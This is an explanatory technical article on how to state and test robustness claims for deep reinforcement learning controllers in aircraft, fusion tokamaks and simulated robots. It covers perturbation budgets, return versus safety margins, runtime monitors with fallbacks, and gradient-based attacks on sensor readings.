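# Testing whether deep reinforcement learning controllers are robust enough for safety-critical use

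## Why a learned controller must be shown robust before it is used

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns how to act by trial and error. A training algorithm scores the results of the network's actions and adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have begun to use trained networks to control physical systems, including aircraft, robots and the magnets of fusion experiments. Most of the trial and error takes place in a simulator, because an untrained network fails constantly and few real machines would survive the training.

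A controller is robust if it keeps doing its job when conditions differ from those in training, such as when a sensor drifts, an actuator sticks, or the wind blows harder than the model allowed. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing robustness, describes it as key to using reinforcement learning in high-stakes fields. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls for research into the weaknesses of these systems before industry deploys them widely in safety-critical work. The main reason to do this before deployment is the way the controllers are trained.

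### An aircraft on its path

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained a network to keep a small propeller aircraft (4.9 kg, 2.12 m wingspan) on a figure-of-eight path in wind. Their set-up illustrates all the basic terms.

The *state* is everything about the aircraft that affects its next movement: position, velocity, attitude, rates of rotation, and the current settings of the control surfaces and motor. The controller receives an *observation* instead of the state. Here, the observation consists of noisy measurements compared with the values the path calls for, the previous command, how far each actuator is from its limit, and the curvature and slope of the current manoeuvre. The noise in the simulated airspeed reading has a standard deviation of 2 m/s, about a tenth of the aircraft's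 speed of about 21 m/s. The observation does not include the wind.

Every 0.04 seconds, the network turns the observation into an *action*, a correction to the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle. The mapping from observation to action is the *policy*, here a small network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

After each step the simulator pays out a *reward*, a number that expresses how well things are going. For each of the three position axes it is $0.5\,e^{-0.37|d|}$, where $d$ is the error in metres, so a perfect position earns 0.5 and a distant one almost nothing. Smaller terms reward correct attitude and rotation, and deductions discourage commands that change abruptly or press against the actuator limits. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

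$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_t$$

With the aircraft's discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps (four seconds) ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest *expected* return, meaning the average return over many runs with different winds and noise.

What separates control from, say, labelling photographs is the *closed loop*. Each action moves the aircraft, and the movement changes the next observation. A toy calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the controller removes a fraction $g$ of the path error at every step while the wind adds 0.1 m:

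$$e_{k+1}=(1-g)\,e_k+0.1$$

With $g=0.5$ the error settles at 0.2 m. Now suppose the wind is the same but the rudder is more powerful than the designer believed, so that the same commands give $g=2.1$. Each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, so the aircraft swings from side to side, and the swings grow by a tenth at every step. After 50 steps, or two seconds, the error is about 5.5 m and rising.

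A control task is *safety-critical* when failure can injure people or destroy equipment. This depends on how the network is used rather than on the network itself, since a deviation of 25 m is a nuisance over an empty field but may be an accident beside a runway. Certification bodies set requirements for safety-critical tasks, but the engineering problem would exist without them.

### Where such controllers run today

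The richest record comes from fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. The currents in its coils need constant correction. Deep reinforcement learning first controlled the plasma in a real tokamak on TCV, a Swiss machine, in work published in 2022.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, applied the method to a mid-sized experimental tokamak in the United States. Their network learned in a simulator in under a day. On DIII-D, it read the magnetic sensors directly and issued commands for 18 shaping coils every 250 microseconds. It took over from the standard shape controller partway through a discharge (one pulse of plasma), often near the end to avoid disturbing other experiments. One trial lasted three seconds,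 although no training run had exceeded one second. The results were good, with later versions mostly holding the plasma boundary within 1.2 cm of its target on average.

A narrower task is to stop the plasma from drifting up or down. The vertically stretched plasmas that perform best are unstable in that direction, and a plasma that escapes can put severe electromagnetic loads on the machine's structure. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy that held the vertical position in more than ten discharges of a Chinese device. In a comparison over seven of them, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as that of the machine's usual PID controller, which computes its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The network also drove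 its coil with less voltage. But it controlled the position only during short preset windows (200 milliseconds in the discharge shown in detail), and the usual controller ran the rest of the time. Xing and colleagues also surveyed other machines and found that most still use PID or a close relative as their operational baseline.

Some uses of learned controllers do not involve acting on the physical plant. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, October 2026) describes a controller trained to help design the start-up phase of discharges on the EAST tokamak. It works offline and has run only in simulation. In 58 per cent of 1,024 test scenarios, it reached the end in the required magnetic configuration. The figure was 73 or 74 per cent for the lower target currents and 28 per cent for the highest band, where the team suspects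 that many of the targets are not physically achievable.

Flight is in a similar position. The path-following aircraft above exists only in simulation, and Marquis and colleagues name flight tests as future work. They cite earlier field experiments by another group on the easier task of holding a fixed-wing aircraft's attitude. As of autumn 2026, then, no learned controller in these four cases has moved into routine service. The work consists of simulations and trials in which a conventional controller brackets the learned one.

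### Why good results in training are not enough

Training maximises average return, which can hide rare disasters. If one run in a thousand ends in a crash that earns nothing, the mean return falls by only 0.1 per cent. Chance alone produces far larger differences between controllers. When Marquis and colleagues trained four controllers with identical settings under random disturbances, the mean path errors ranged from 4.51 to 5.31 m.

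The shape of the reward can make this worse. Under the formula above, drifting 10 m from the path reduces the aircraft's reward by 0.488 per step on that axis, while drifting from 10 m to 25 m reduces it by only another 0.012. Training on this reward therefore does almost nothing to discourage the larger deviation over the smaller one, though the difference may be what matters most to people on the ground.

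In the aircraft results, the two groups of controllers had similar average errors but differed more in their largest errors. Controllers trained for 500 rounds under random disturbances had a mean path error of 4.94 m in a common test. The mean was 4.21 m for controllers trained for as long against an adversary, a second network that chose the disturbances to make them fail. The first group occasionally strayed as far as 25 m, while the second rarely passed 15 m. Errors could exceed 25 m under other disturbances, because those in the test, the same for both groups, came from an adversary trained against a different controller. They were difficult conditions but not the worst possible for these networks.

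All of that happened in a simulator, which never matches the real system exactly. The two can differ at several points in the control loop. Gu and colleagues distinguish disturbances to the controller's observations, to its actions, and to its environment. They report that policies trained in idealised conditions often fail catastrophically in real ones.

The EXL-50U experiment gives a measured example, even though the team built its simulator carefully. Xing and colleagues reconstructed the plasma's behaviour from recorded discharges and updated the model every 10 milliseconds. To match the recordings, they still had to multiply the simulated position signal by 2.3 in one discharge and 2.6 in another, and add realistic noise. Without these corrections, one of the two simulated plasmas tended to break away where the real one had only oscillated. They then ran the trained policy on the machine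 with its weights frozen. In the discharge they show in detail, it kept the plasma near the centre for the first 100 milliseconds. Then the plasma current began to ramp down, the plant no longer resembled the training model, and the position drifted while the oscillation grew.

On DIII-D, the gap was related to heat. The first generation of networks kept shape and position errors below 2 cm at low plasma pressure, but the errors rose as the heating beams raised the pressure. Subbotin and colleagues then changed how the simulator treated temperature and density, and the second generation showed no such trend in the conditions they tried. This is encouraging, but it also shows the difficulty, because they fixed the weakness only after the test had exposed it.

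A classical design offers some protection against errors of this sort because it can come with stability margins. In the toy loop, the correction strength can rise from 0.5 to 2 before the swings stop dying out, so the design tolerates a fourfold error in the rudder's power. Control engineers call this factor the gain margin. The phase margin measures how much extra lag the loop can absorb. The designer can compare these margins with the expected errors, such as a position signal that is wrong by a factor of 2.3, and judge whether the loop will stay stable.

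Reinforcement learning produces no such number. The aircraft's network responds differently to a one-metre error depending on the throttle setting and whether the aircraft is turning or in level flight, so there is no single $g$. An engineer can approximate the network by a straight line around one operating point and compute a margin there, but that margin holds only near that point, and problems tend to arise farther away.

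Whether a controller is classical or learned does not settle whether it is safe. Under its present conventional control, EXL-50U lost 38 per cent of 251 recent discharges to disruptions (sudden losses of the plasma), and vertical displacement accounted for 77 per cent of the identified causes. In simulation, a linear quadratic regulator, a classical design that relies on an explicit model of the plant, settled with a lasting offset when Xing and colleagues applied it to a discharge other than the one they had designed it for. A margin also depends on a model, but it gives the engineer a quantity to check, and testing has to supply that quantity for a learned controller.

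These weaknesses can compound in a closed loop. A wrong action moves the system into a slightly unusual state, which produces an observation that was rare in training, so the network's next action is more likely to be wrong too. The system often recovers because the network has learned to correct ordinary errors, but not always. A test that feeds the network recorded observations one at a time and checks each action will miss this problem, because the network's actions don't affect the observations that follow.

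### The first demonstration, on Atari games

Researchers already knew that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the same method worked on networks that choose actions, and showed how small a disturbance can be and still do harm. The researchers described their study as the first to test this on trained policies.

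The experiments used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). The attack altered each screen image before the policy received it, using the network's own gradients to find the most harmful direction of change. Its three variants set a budget for the change to each pixel, the overall size of the change, or the sum of all changes. The third variant lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily, and it generally did the most damage for the same nominal budget.

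Changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the game score by half or more. An 8-bit image cannot represent so small a difference. Policies trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable, DQN's more than the others. The attacker did not need access to the network, because changes computed on a separately trained policy for the same game still lowered the score. In most games this held even when the other policy had been trained with a different algorithm, though the effect shrank as the attacker knew less.

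The experiment used games, so its results don't apply directly to a physical plant. Each Atari policy read four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and slight changes to all of them can add up to a large effect on the policy's output. A flight controller reads a few dozen numbers, so changes of the same size add up to much less. An aircraft also has inertia, which smooths out brief errors. But a failure in flight can do harm that a lost game does not. The experiment showed that a high score is weak evidence of how a policy behaves under inputs chosen to hurt it, and it left open how far the problem extends to machines.

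### The case for guarding the controller instead

Many engineers would argue that the learned part need not be robust at all. The network can fly the aircraft under a monitor, with a simpler controller taking over when the monitor detects a problem. In their view, if the monitor and the simpler controller are sound, the whole system is safe however fragile the network is. This is a serious position, and conventional safety engineering has long built trustworthy systems from untrustworthy parts.

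Fusion researchers are already moving toward safeguards around learned controllers. Subbotin and colleagues propose that a future power plant define a strict range of normal operation, matched to the training conditions, and treat anything outside it as a failure that triggers machine protection. Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, see problems with reinforcement learning in moving from simulation to reality and in machine protection. In their experiments on TCV, they used a network trained without reinforcement learning that outputs only target currents for the coils. Classical controllers between the network and the hardware enforce the limits. At Princeton, a framework called PACMAN coordinates several machine-learning models for plasma control and checks incoming measurements for errors. According to SciTechDaily's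 *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, it has succeeded in five experiments on a working device.

Using a monitor reduces what anyone has to prove about the network, but it also adds a claim that the monitor is robust, and several parts of that claim could be false.

The monitor must be able to recognise danger from the signals it has. On DIII-D, plasma temperature and pressure affected how well the early networks performed, but Subbotin and colleagues note that such quantities are rarely available in real time. A rule to stop outside the training range is only as reliable as the measurement used to detect when the system has left that range. If the monitor reads the same sensors as the controller, one bad sensor can give both of them false readings. In the Atari attack, a check on whether the image looked normal would have passed pictures that halved the score.

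It must also act early enough. In an unstable system a displacement $z_0$ grows roughly as $z_0e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the growth rate. If the fallback can recover from displacements up to $z_{\max}$, the time available for detecting the problem, switching over and starting the correction is

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{z_{\max}}{z_0}$$

If, for illustration, the growth rate is 100 per second, the monitor reacts at 1 cm and the fallback can cope with 5 cm, the whole chain has 16 milliseconds. A fallback that works well from a calm start may be useless at the end of that interval, so a fair test has to start it from the states in which the learned controller leaves the system. In the EXL-50U discharge, control went back to the conventional system while the plasma current was falling and the oscillation had already grown, and large vertical motion followed. The falling current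 alone may have caused that motion, so the episode does not prove that the handover was at fault, but a test that began from a steady plasma could not have revealed a handover problem of this kind.

An overly sensitive monitor does not solve the problem. One of the DIII-D networks had trained on a plasma with only short bursts of heating, yet it controlled a hotter plasma under continuous heating of 7.5 megawatts, with larger errors that disappeared when the heating stopped. A monitor that tripped at the edge of the training range would have ended a run that was going tolerably well, wasting a tokamak discharge. In an aircraft, each handover is a disturbance, and a fragile network under a strict monitor will cause many handovers.

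If a monitor can switch control from the neural network to a simple fallback, safety may well be easier to show, because the fallback is easier to analyse than the network. But testers must then search for failures in the monitor, the switch and the fallback as well as the network, and a disturbance that the monitor misses matters more than one that only disrupts the policy.

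## Stating the robustness claim so that a test can refute it

Someone has to write down what a controller should withstand before anyone searches it for failures. "Robust to sensor noise" is too vague. Suppose the path-following aircraft strays 20 m when its airspeed reading is 3 m/s too high. Its designers can answer that a 3 m/s error is a fault rather than noise, or that 20 m is tolerable over open country, and a tester has no grounds to disagree from that wording alone.

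### What a complete claim contains

A claim applies to one version of one controller. Marquis and colleagues trained four aircraft controllers with identical settings and got different networks, so a test result for one such controller is weak evidence about the others. The version includes the network's weights, any filter that cleans the readings, how fast the control loop runs, and whether the policy chooses actions partly at random or always takes the most likely one. Retraining produces a new controller, which needs a new test.

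The operating domain specifies the paths, speeds, loads and weather for which the operator may switch the controller on. The disturbance set covers what may go wrong once the controller is on. The property is a condition that each run either meets or fails, such as staying within 15 m of the path.

The time horizon matters because errors can compound in a closed loop. At 25 steps per second, a path error that grows by 1 per cent per step increases by only 28 per cent in one second, which a short test would probably miss. After 20 seconds, the error is 145 times its original size.

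Finally, the claim must hold either always or with a stated probability. With numbers chosen for illustration, an "always" claim for the aircraft could read:

> Controller version 3.2, with its input filter and a 25 Hz loop, keeps the 4.9 kg aircraft within 15 m of a figure-of-eight path for 120 seconds. It does so in every run that starts within 3 m of the path at 19 to 23 m/s, in steady wind of up to 6 m/s, provided the airspeed reading is never wrong by more than 4 m/s and the other readings stay within their listed limits.

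Write $e_t$ for the path error at time $t$, $S_0$ for the permitted starting states, $W$ for the disturbance set and $T$ for the horizon. The claim is then

$$\max_{0\le t\le T} e_t(s_0,w)\le 15\text{ m}\quad\text{for every } s_0\in S_0 \text{ and } w\in W$$

A single run that satisfies the conditions and leaves the 15 m band refutes it.

A probability claim needs a distribution in place of a set. It might state that, with airspeed errors drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m/s and winds drawn from the airfield's records, the aircraft leaves the band in at most one flight in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent refers to the test, which would wrongly pass a controller with a true failure rate above one in 1,000 at most 5 per cent of the time. A single failure does not refute this claim, particularly if the tester searched for it, because the claim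 allows for some failures. In a mixed form of the claim, an adversary may choose the sensor errors but the wind stays random, and the failure probability must remain below the limit for every permitted adversary.

Disturbances chosen by an attacker often do far more harm than random ones. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, disturbed the commands of simulated walking robots. A policy trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, earned an average return of 4,324 on a two-legged robot called Walker2d. Random errors up to a fixed size reduced this by 1 per cent, and errors that the strongest attacker chose within the same limit reduced it by 69 per cent. On a four-legged robot, Ant, the return was 2,964 undisturbed, 2,429 with random errors and −114 with chosen ones. "Robust to actuator errors" would fairly describe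 the Walker2d policy if the errors were random, but would be badly wrong if an attacker chose them.

### Where disturbance can enter

Reinforcement learning theory describes a control task as a *Markov decision process*. Besides the states, actions, rewards and discount factor, it has a rule $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A disturbance can enter this process at five places, which fit into one description of a run:

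$$s_0\in S_0,\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim\tilde p(\cdot\mid s_t,\;a_t+\delta_t,\;o_t)$$

The function $\nu$ disturbs the observation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, named this model the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. The policy receives $\nu(s)$ in place of the true state $s$, and the adversary must choose $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. In most experiments, this set contains every reading in which no component differs from the truth by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget:

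$$B_\varepsilon(s)=\{x:\ \|x-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

The environment still evolves from the true state. A faulty satellite fix does not change where a car is, but the car may steer into a wall because the policy acts on the wrong position.

The term $\delta_t$ disturbs the action. Nie and colleagues limit each component of $\delta_t$ to $\varepsilon$ and let the adversary choose a new value at every step. For the aircraft, the disturbance could represent a rudder that moves slightly more or less than commanded.

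Changed dynamics replace the rule $p$ with another rule $\tilde p$ from a stated set. This model, called a *robust Markov decision process*, suits errors in physical quantities such as mass or length. The claim has to state whether $\tilde p$ stays the same throughout a run. An aircraft may be 10 per cent heavier than its designers assumed, but its mass does not jump from one step to the next. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) point out that sets which allow a separate choice of $\tilde p$ for each state and action usually lead to overcautious policies and to problems that are very hard or impossible to solve.

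A disturbance can also change only the starting state. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies this in Overcooked, a game in which characters make and serve soup. The adversary looks for the starting layout $\hat s_0$ that gives the lowest expected return, subject to $\mathbb{D}(s_0,\hat s_0)\le\varepsilon$. Here $\mathbb{D}$ counts changes to the kitchen, such as placing an onion on an empty counter, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is three changes. The altered layout must also be one that ordinary play could have produced.

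Other agents enter the model through $o_t$, the action of a second player in the same world. The model is then a two-player Markov game in which the opponent is bounded by what it can physically do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, explain how this differs from a disturbed observation. An opponent whose behaviour is fixed is part of the environment, so the policy still faces an ordinary Markov decision process. If a fixed adversary disturbs the observations instead, the policy can no longer tell which state it is in and generally needs a memory of past observations to do well.

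### Robustness to one disturbance does not carry over to another

The toy control loop, with its correction strength $g$ and 0.1 m of wind per step, shows why. The wind causes a steady error of $0.1/g$, which is 0.5 m for a gentle controller ($g=0.2$) and 0.1 m for a sharp one ($g=1$). But the loop is stable only while the effective correction strength is below 2, so the gentle controller stays stable with a rudder up to ten times as powerful as expected, and the sharp one only up to twice as powerful.

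Random noise in the position reading, with standard deviation $\sigma$, makes the aircraft wander with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{g}{2-g}}$$

This is $\sigma/3$ for the gentle controller and $\sigma$ for the sharp one. The sharp controller is therefore more robust to wind but less robust to a strong rudder and to a noisy sensor, and no setting of $g$ is best against all three.

Learned policies can be fragile in this way even without a neural network. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues showed this with an agent that used a table to look up its best action on a small grid with a goal and several traps. The agent reached the goal every time when it knew its position, but an adversary that could shift its perceived position by one cell could repeatedly make it run into a trap. Smoothing would not help, because the agent has no network to smooth and its table is exactly right when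 its readings are perfect.

Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues, lets testers compare these disturbances side by side on more than 60 tasks. The tester attaches a "disruptor" to the observation, the action or the environment, singly or in combination. A disruptor can add random noise, apply adversarially chosen disturbances, or alter the robot's body or its surroundings. The tester also sets how often the disruptor acts. The disturbance set should include this frequency, because disturbing the readings every 50 steps harmed a PPO policy on Ant more than doing so every 100 steps.

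The benchmark's results show weaknesses at every entry point. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, normally distributed noise in either the readings or the commands quickly reduced a PPO policy's return, which fell most when the policy had been trained without noise. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, still did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied, or when a one-legged robot's torso and foot changed length. ATLA, which Zhang and colleagues developed in 2021 to handle disturbed observations, was less robust than another method, RSC, when the position of a door and the height of its handle varied together.

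These comparisons are suggestive, but they do not directly test whether a finished controller's robustness to one disturbance transfers to another. Gu and colleagues trained ATLA and RSC in the altered surroundings, so the result compares two training methods.

Wang and Liu come closer to that. One of the policies they tested was trained with RADIAL, a method that protects against small changes to the observation. When they altered the starting layout in six kitchens, this policy lost between 62 and 93 per cent of its score, falling from 303.5 to 25.3 in one of them. It still held up somewhat better than ordinary policies in most kitchens, so the protection carried over a little. Its training covered changes of at most 1/255 per input, and a larger limit might have helped more. However, RADIAL had prepared the policy for slight changes to all inputs, while an onion on a counter is a large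 and permanent change to a few of them.

A claim should list each kind of disturbance and state which ones may occur together, because a controller that can handle a sensor error or a gust alone may fail when both occur at once.

### Choosing the perturbation budget

For a real machine, the budget should start from the sensor's specification, which usually gives a maximum constant error (the bias), the random noise, and the drift with temperature or age. Each reading then has its own limit in its own units. The limit should be zero for inputs that come from the computer's memory rather than from a sensor, such as the aircraft network's own previous command and the curvature of the planned path.

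Random noise complicates the choice because it has no strict maximum. The illustrative claim for the aircraft covers airspeed errors only up to 4 m/s, which is two standard deviations of the simulated noise. If the noise is normally distributed, 4.6 per cent of readings exceed that limit. A 120-second flight contains 3,000 readings, so about 136 of them would break the condition, and the claim would apply to practically no real flight. With a limit of five standard deviations, or 10 m/s, only about one flight in 600 would contain a larger error.

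But an adversary allowed to add errors of up to 10 m/s can add the full 10 m/s at every step, always in the same direction. The reading would then be wrong by about half the aircraft's speed for two minutes, an error no healthy sensor would produce. Independent noise largely cancels over time, so averaging the 25 readings in a second reduces its standard deviation from 2 to 0.4 m/s. A better disturbance set would limit the average error as well as each single error. For a sensor with a bias of at most 1 m/s, it could limit single errors to 11 m/s and the average error over any second to 3 m/s. A blocked or frozen sensor fits neither limit, so the claim should list it as a separate fault or explicitly exclude it.

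Most academic tests instead attack the observations of robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine, with fixed budgets of 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) keeps these values so that its results remain comparable with earlier papers. That is a good reason, because if every team chose its own budget, each could pick the one at which its method looked best.

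However, the convention was never meant to represent a particular sensor. It applies one number to every component of the observation, whether an angle or a speed. Researchers commonly divide each reading by its typical spread before the network receives it, and a budget of 0.15 then means 0.15 of that spread. For the aircraft, assuming a spread of 2.5 m/s in the airspeed reading, the budget would be 0.375 m/s, and about 85 per cent of the ordinary noisy readings would have a larger error. A policy could therefore pass at the conventional budget without being shown to tolerate routine sensor noise.

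A tester who uses a published result should therefore convert its budget into physical units and compare it with the sensor error listed on the data sheet. If the budget is smaller than that error, the result is useful for choosing between training methods but does not support a claim about the machine. Even a budget derived from the data sheet depends on assumptions about how the sensor will behave in service.

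### A fall in return and a breach of safety

Most of this research measures robustness by return, which can rank the same policies in several ways. In the HalfCheetah tests by Andam and colleagues, a policy trained with WocaR-RL had a return of 5,666 without an attack and −89 under the worst attack tried. A policy trained with RADIAL fell from 4,054 to 4,028, and one trained with the team's own method, RaC-SA, fell from 4,983 to 4,802. Of the three, WocaR-RL had the highest return without an attack, RADIAL lost the smallest share of its return, and RaC-SA had the highest return under attack. "Most robust" could mean either RADIAL or RaC-SA.

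None of these figures shows whether a policy broke a safety limit. Two hypothetical aircraft controllers, A and B, each fly for 120 seconds with a 15 m limit on position error. The reward is the undiscounted position term from the aircraft's training, for one axis. Without disturbance, each controller holds an error of 1 m. Under disturbance, A's error drifts up to a steady 2 m, while B's stays at 1 m except for two seconds at 25 m.

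| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Return without disturbance | 1,036 | 1,036 |
| Return under disturbance | 716 | 1,019 |
| Fall in return | 31% | 1.7% |
| Largest path error | 2 m | 25 m |
| Within the 15 m limit | Yes | No |

Only A stays within the limit, although B is much more robust when measured by return. Two bad seconds out of 120 can reduce B's return by at most a sixtieth, because the position term never falls below zero.

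This affects the attack as well as the score. An adversary that minimises return would push both controllers into long, mediocre flights, because that costs them the most reward. It might never look for the brief excursion that breaks the limit. For a safety claim, the adversary should instead minimise the smallest margin during the run:

$$m=\min_{0\le t\le T}\,(15-e_t)$$

A negative $m$ is a violation, and a small positive one tells the tester that the search is getting close.

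Researchers in safe reinforcement learning already separate the two quantities. In the general form that Andam and colleagues describe, training maximises return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. This is an improvement, but the expected cost can stay below the limit even if a few runs end in disaster, just as the average return can stay high. A claim that every run stays within 15 m is stricter, so a policy trained under a cost limit needs a separate test against it.

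The claim should name the physical failure, and the tester should record that failure directly. Return is still useful as a smooth signal that helps a search get started, and a large drop in return often accompanies a physical failure. For example, a walking robot that falls over stops collecting reward.

### Budgets that no controller could withstand

A very large budget makes the test uninformative. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that the problem can become trivial if the adversary may replace the state with anything. For example, an adversary that reports "on the path, flying level" at every step gives the controller no information about the aircraft's actual state.

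Less extreme budgets can also be impossible. If the wind can push the aircraft sideways by 0.3 m per step and full rudder can correct only 0.2 m, the error grows by 0.1 m per step under any policy, and the aircraft leaves the 15 m band after six seconds. With disturbed observations, the problem arises when two states require opposite actions but the adversary can produce the same reading in both. If the position reading can be wrong by 10 m, an aircraft 10 m to the left of its path and one 10 m to the right can both receive a reading of zero. A memoryless policy, which uses only the current reading, must treat them alike. A policy that remembers earlier readings and commands may be able to tell them apart, so it may withstand a budget that defeats every memoryless policy.

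A tester can investigate whether a failure is due to the policy or to an impossible task by running other controllers under the same disturbances, including an idealised one with access to the true state. If any controller with the same sensors succeeds, the task is possible and the failure is due to the policy under test. If even the idealised controller fails, the task may well be impossible, although a better controller could still exist.

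Impossible tasks are especially harmful in adversarial training, where the policy learns while an adversary disturbs it. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover even if the adversary removes almost all the information in the observation. If the adversary does the same on the bridge, no amount of training will get the agent across. The agent then either learns nothing useful or learns to avoid the bridge, even when it is the only way to the goal.

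Their remedy, the *reward-preserving attack*, adjusts the strength of the disturbance to the situation. For a state $s$ and action $a$, let $Q_{\text{nom}}$ be the best expected return that any policy could still achieve without disturbance, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best it could achieve under the worst permitted attack. An attack $\xi$ preserves a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward if a policy adapted to that attack could still achieve

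$$Q_{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr]$$

If the best return is 100 without disturbance and 20 under the worst attack, $\alpha=0.6$ permits only attacks under which the agent can still achieve a return of at least 68. The adversary can therefore use strong attacks in open country but only weak ones on the bridge.

The definition depends on optimal policies, which nobody can compute for a large task. Schott and colleagues instead use a slowly updated copy of the policy being trained. A second network estimates the return for different attack strengths, and the adversary generally stays at or below the largest strength that meets the condition.

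The method was tested on HalfCheetah with disturbed observations. Policies trained against one fixed attack strength were robust near that strength but did poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Training with random strengths gave broader protection. Reward-preserving training with $\alpha=0.6$ did better than both at every non-zero strength tested and also kept a higher return without any attack. The evidence is still thin because the tests covered only one robot, attacks on observations, and three training runs per setting.

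The weakness of fixed-strength training also applies to testing. A claim with a budget of $\varepsilon$ covers every error up to $\varepsilon$, so an attack that always uses an error of size $\varepsilon$ leaves most of the claim untested. The tester should also try smaller errors.

The reward-preserving set is much less suitable as a definition of what a controller must withstand. It depends on estimates made with a particular policy, so two controllers could face different disturbances under the same value of $\alpha$. It also excludes the strongest disturbances where recovery is hardest. That is sensible in training, where the policy needs a task it can learn from, but in service a gust over a narrow approach can be as strong as one over open country. If no controller could withstand the gust there, the operating domain should exclude that approach in such winds, and the gust should stay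 in the disturbance set.

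## Attacking the controller's sensor readings

Once a claim states how wrong a sensor may be, the simplest test is to add random errors up to that size and run the controller many times. A system with a single state variable shows how badly this can mislead. Let $x$ be the system's distance from its set point, and suppose that without control the distance grows by a fifth at every step. The controller reads the distance with an error $\delta$ and pushes back:

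$$x_{k+1}=1.2\,x_k+u_k,\qquad u_k=-0.7\,(x_k+\delta_k),\qquad |\delta_k|\le 0.1$$

The claim is that $|x|$ never exceeds 0.13. Putting the two equations together gives the closed loop:

$$x_{k+1}=0.5\,x_k-0.7\,\delta_k$$

With a perfect sensor, the distance halves at every step, so the loop looks stable. But if the sensor reads 0.1 too low at every step, $x$ goes from zero to 0.07, 0.105, 0.1225 and 0.131. It passes the limit at the fourth step and continues towards 0.14.

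If a tester draws each error independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, the standard deviation of $x$ is about 0.047, so the limit is 2.8 standard deviations away. A normally distributed $x$ would be beyond the limit in about one step in 190. This $x$ is beyond it in only about three steps in a million, because getting there takes several large errors in a row in the same direction. The latest error must be at least 86 per cent of the maximum, the one before it at least 71 per cent, and the one before that at least 43 per cent. The chance that ten test runs of 3,000 steps each would all show no failure is therefore about 90 per cent.

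A badly calibrated sensor that always reads low can produce the harmful error without an attacker. Random noise misses it because independent errors mostly cancel. Drawing only the two extreme errors, +0.1 and −0.1, with equal probability works much better. This spreads $x$ evenly between −0.14 and 0.14, so it is outside the limit in 7 per cent of steps. The method works well with one reading, but a controller with 30 readings has about a billion combinations of extreme errors, and in most of them the effects partly cancel.

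### Following the gradient

A tester who has the network's weights can calculate a damaging combination instead of guessing. The gradient gives the network's response to a small change in each reading. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which comes from work on image classifiers, uses it once. If $J$ is a loss that measures how far the network's answer for input $x$ is from the correct label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the attack adds

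$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\bigr)$$

Close to $x$, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each reading's error times its gradient. That sum is largest when every error is as large as permitted and has the same sign as its gradient. For example, if two readings have gradients of 3 and −0.5 and each error is limited to 0.1, the errors that raise the loss most are +0.1 and −0.1, and the loss rises by about 0.35.

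Huang and colleagues used this method in their 2017 attack on Atari policies. They chose it because it needs little computation, and accepted that it might succeed somewhat less often than a slower attack. A policy has no correct labels, however, because nobody knows the best action for every screen. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing policies, explains that the attacker instead assumes the policy is already optimal and treats its preferred action $a^*$ as the correct label. The attack then makes that action less likely.

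A neural network is curved, so a gradient calculated at the true reading may point the wrong way a short distance from it. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used this form against DQN, which gives every action a score $Q$ and takes the highest:

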